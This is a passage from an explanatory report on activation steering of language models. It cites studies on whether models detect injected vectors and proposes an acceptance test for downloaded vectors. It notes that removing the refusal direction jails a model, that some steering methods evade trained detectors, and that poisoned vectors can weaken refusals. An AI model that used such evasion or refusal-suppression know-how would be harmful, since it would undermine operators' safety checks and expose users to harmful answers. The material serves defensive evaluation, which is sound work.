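*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) instead tests models without such training. The table shows results from both papers, which used different vectors and strengths.

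| Model | Preparation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | Trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Trained to detect steering | 43.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | None | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low rate, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa list only 125 unsteered trials in their evaluation. No false alarms in 125 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, or 240 false alarms a day at the example service. In a separate test of where to add the vector, their trained Gemma 2 model had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%.

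The training also didn't produce a general detector. The trained Gemma 2 model detected at least 89% of vectors made by averaging hidden states or by most of the related methods that gave similar directions. It detected 3% or less of the vectors from two methods that gave quite different directions, even though these vectors were equally long. Attackers could choose one of those two methods. The study did not include a poisoned formatting vector, so its detection rate is unknown.

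For the last row of the table, the researchers removed the refusal direction, which is also a way to jailbreak a model. No operator would want to improve detection that way. The same paper reports fewer detections and more false alarms when the researchers asked the model only whether it noticed anything unusual, without mentioning possible injections. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), by contrast, adding details to the prompt about how a model might access its earlier hidden states raised detection to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

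#### What a "yes" means

A model may say yes only because steering has made it more inclined to say yes in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a test in which this happened to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. According to the paper, larger models may not have this problem.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its hidden states. Four open-weight models still often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Their answers seem to show only that something is unusual, which could equally be a strange prompt, so they would do little to help an investigator tell steering from a text attack.

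The scoring can also make detection look more reliable than it would be in deployment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) excludes garbled and off-topic replies from its detection rates, which makes sense for studying introspection. An operator has to count them as missed detections, because they don't raise an alarm.

A more basic problem is that the example service steers every request on purpose, so even a perfect detector would flag all of them. The company needs to know whether the vector is the approved one and whether it weakens refusals, which these experiments don't test. Detection would be more useful to a company that never steers its model.

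#### Detection does not bring resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether the trained models resisted steering better and found that they didn't. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering garbled the original models' replies, which then didn't count as the intended wrong answer.

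The safety results are more worrying, because the training itself evidently weakened the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals. Without steering, the model complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With the strongest steering, the rates were 19% and 55%. The training also lowered Gemma 2's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the training raised the score only to 33.2%, though it did not reduce detection.

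There is some evidence that a model can resist steering without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes interrupted an answer that steering had pushed off topic and returned to the question. The other four models tested rarely did. The experiments steered models towards irrelevant content, so they don't show that the Llama model would recover its refusals after someone suppressed them.

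### An acceptance test for a downloaded vector

The company can combine the useful checks into one test, which should take a day or two. The limits below are judgements and could be stricter for a service with more at stake.

1. Record the vector's source, hash, layer and strength, the model it was made for and the person responsible. Reject any file that contains more than the expected numbers.
2. Recompute the vector from the company's own texts. If that isn't possible, recompute it from the publisher's texts and reject it if the numbers don't match.
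3. Measure its cosine with the refusal direction. Reject it if the cosine is more than 0.10 towards suppressing refusals, but don't treat a lower figure as a pass.
4. Send 300 harmful requests of several kinds, with and without the vector, using the live system's prompt and sampling options. Repeat the test with a few known jailbreaks. Reject the vector if it adds more than three harmful answers in either test.
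5. Send harmless requests, including product comparisons, with and without the vector. Check that the advertised behaviour appears and look for new refusals, false statements and favoured brands.
6. If the company changes the strength, projects the vector or adds another one, repeat steps 4 and 5 on the final combination.

Step 4 is strict enough to reject some clean vectors. With the clean bold vector in the poisoning study, the model gave harmful answers to 15 of 300 requests (5%). If the model answered almost none of them without steering, the vector would fail step 4. The company could then try a lower steering strength or go back to an instruction in the system prompt.

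### When to reopen the threat model

A vector that passes is safe only for the system the company tested. The company should repeat the acceptance test and review its list of threats when any of these things happen:

- It replaces, fine-tunes or compresses the model, any of which can change the hidden states.
- An engineer changes the vector, its layer or its strength, or updates the steering library.
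- Someone edits the system prompt, chat template or output filter, since the test results depended on them.
- The assistant gets a new tool, long-term memory or access to private data, so that a harmful answer could become a harmful action.
- The company starts to offer steering controls to developers or moves to shared hardware.
- The daily test requests produce more harmful answers than usual, or customers report a pattern of biased answers.
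- Researchers publish an attack that gets past one of the checks, or somebody reports a malicious vector in a real service.
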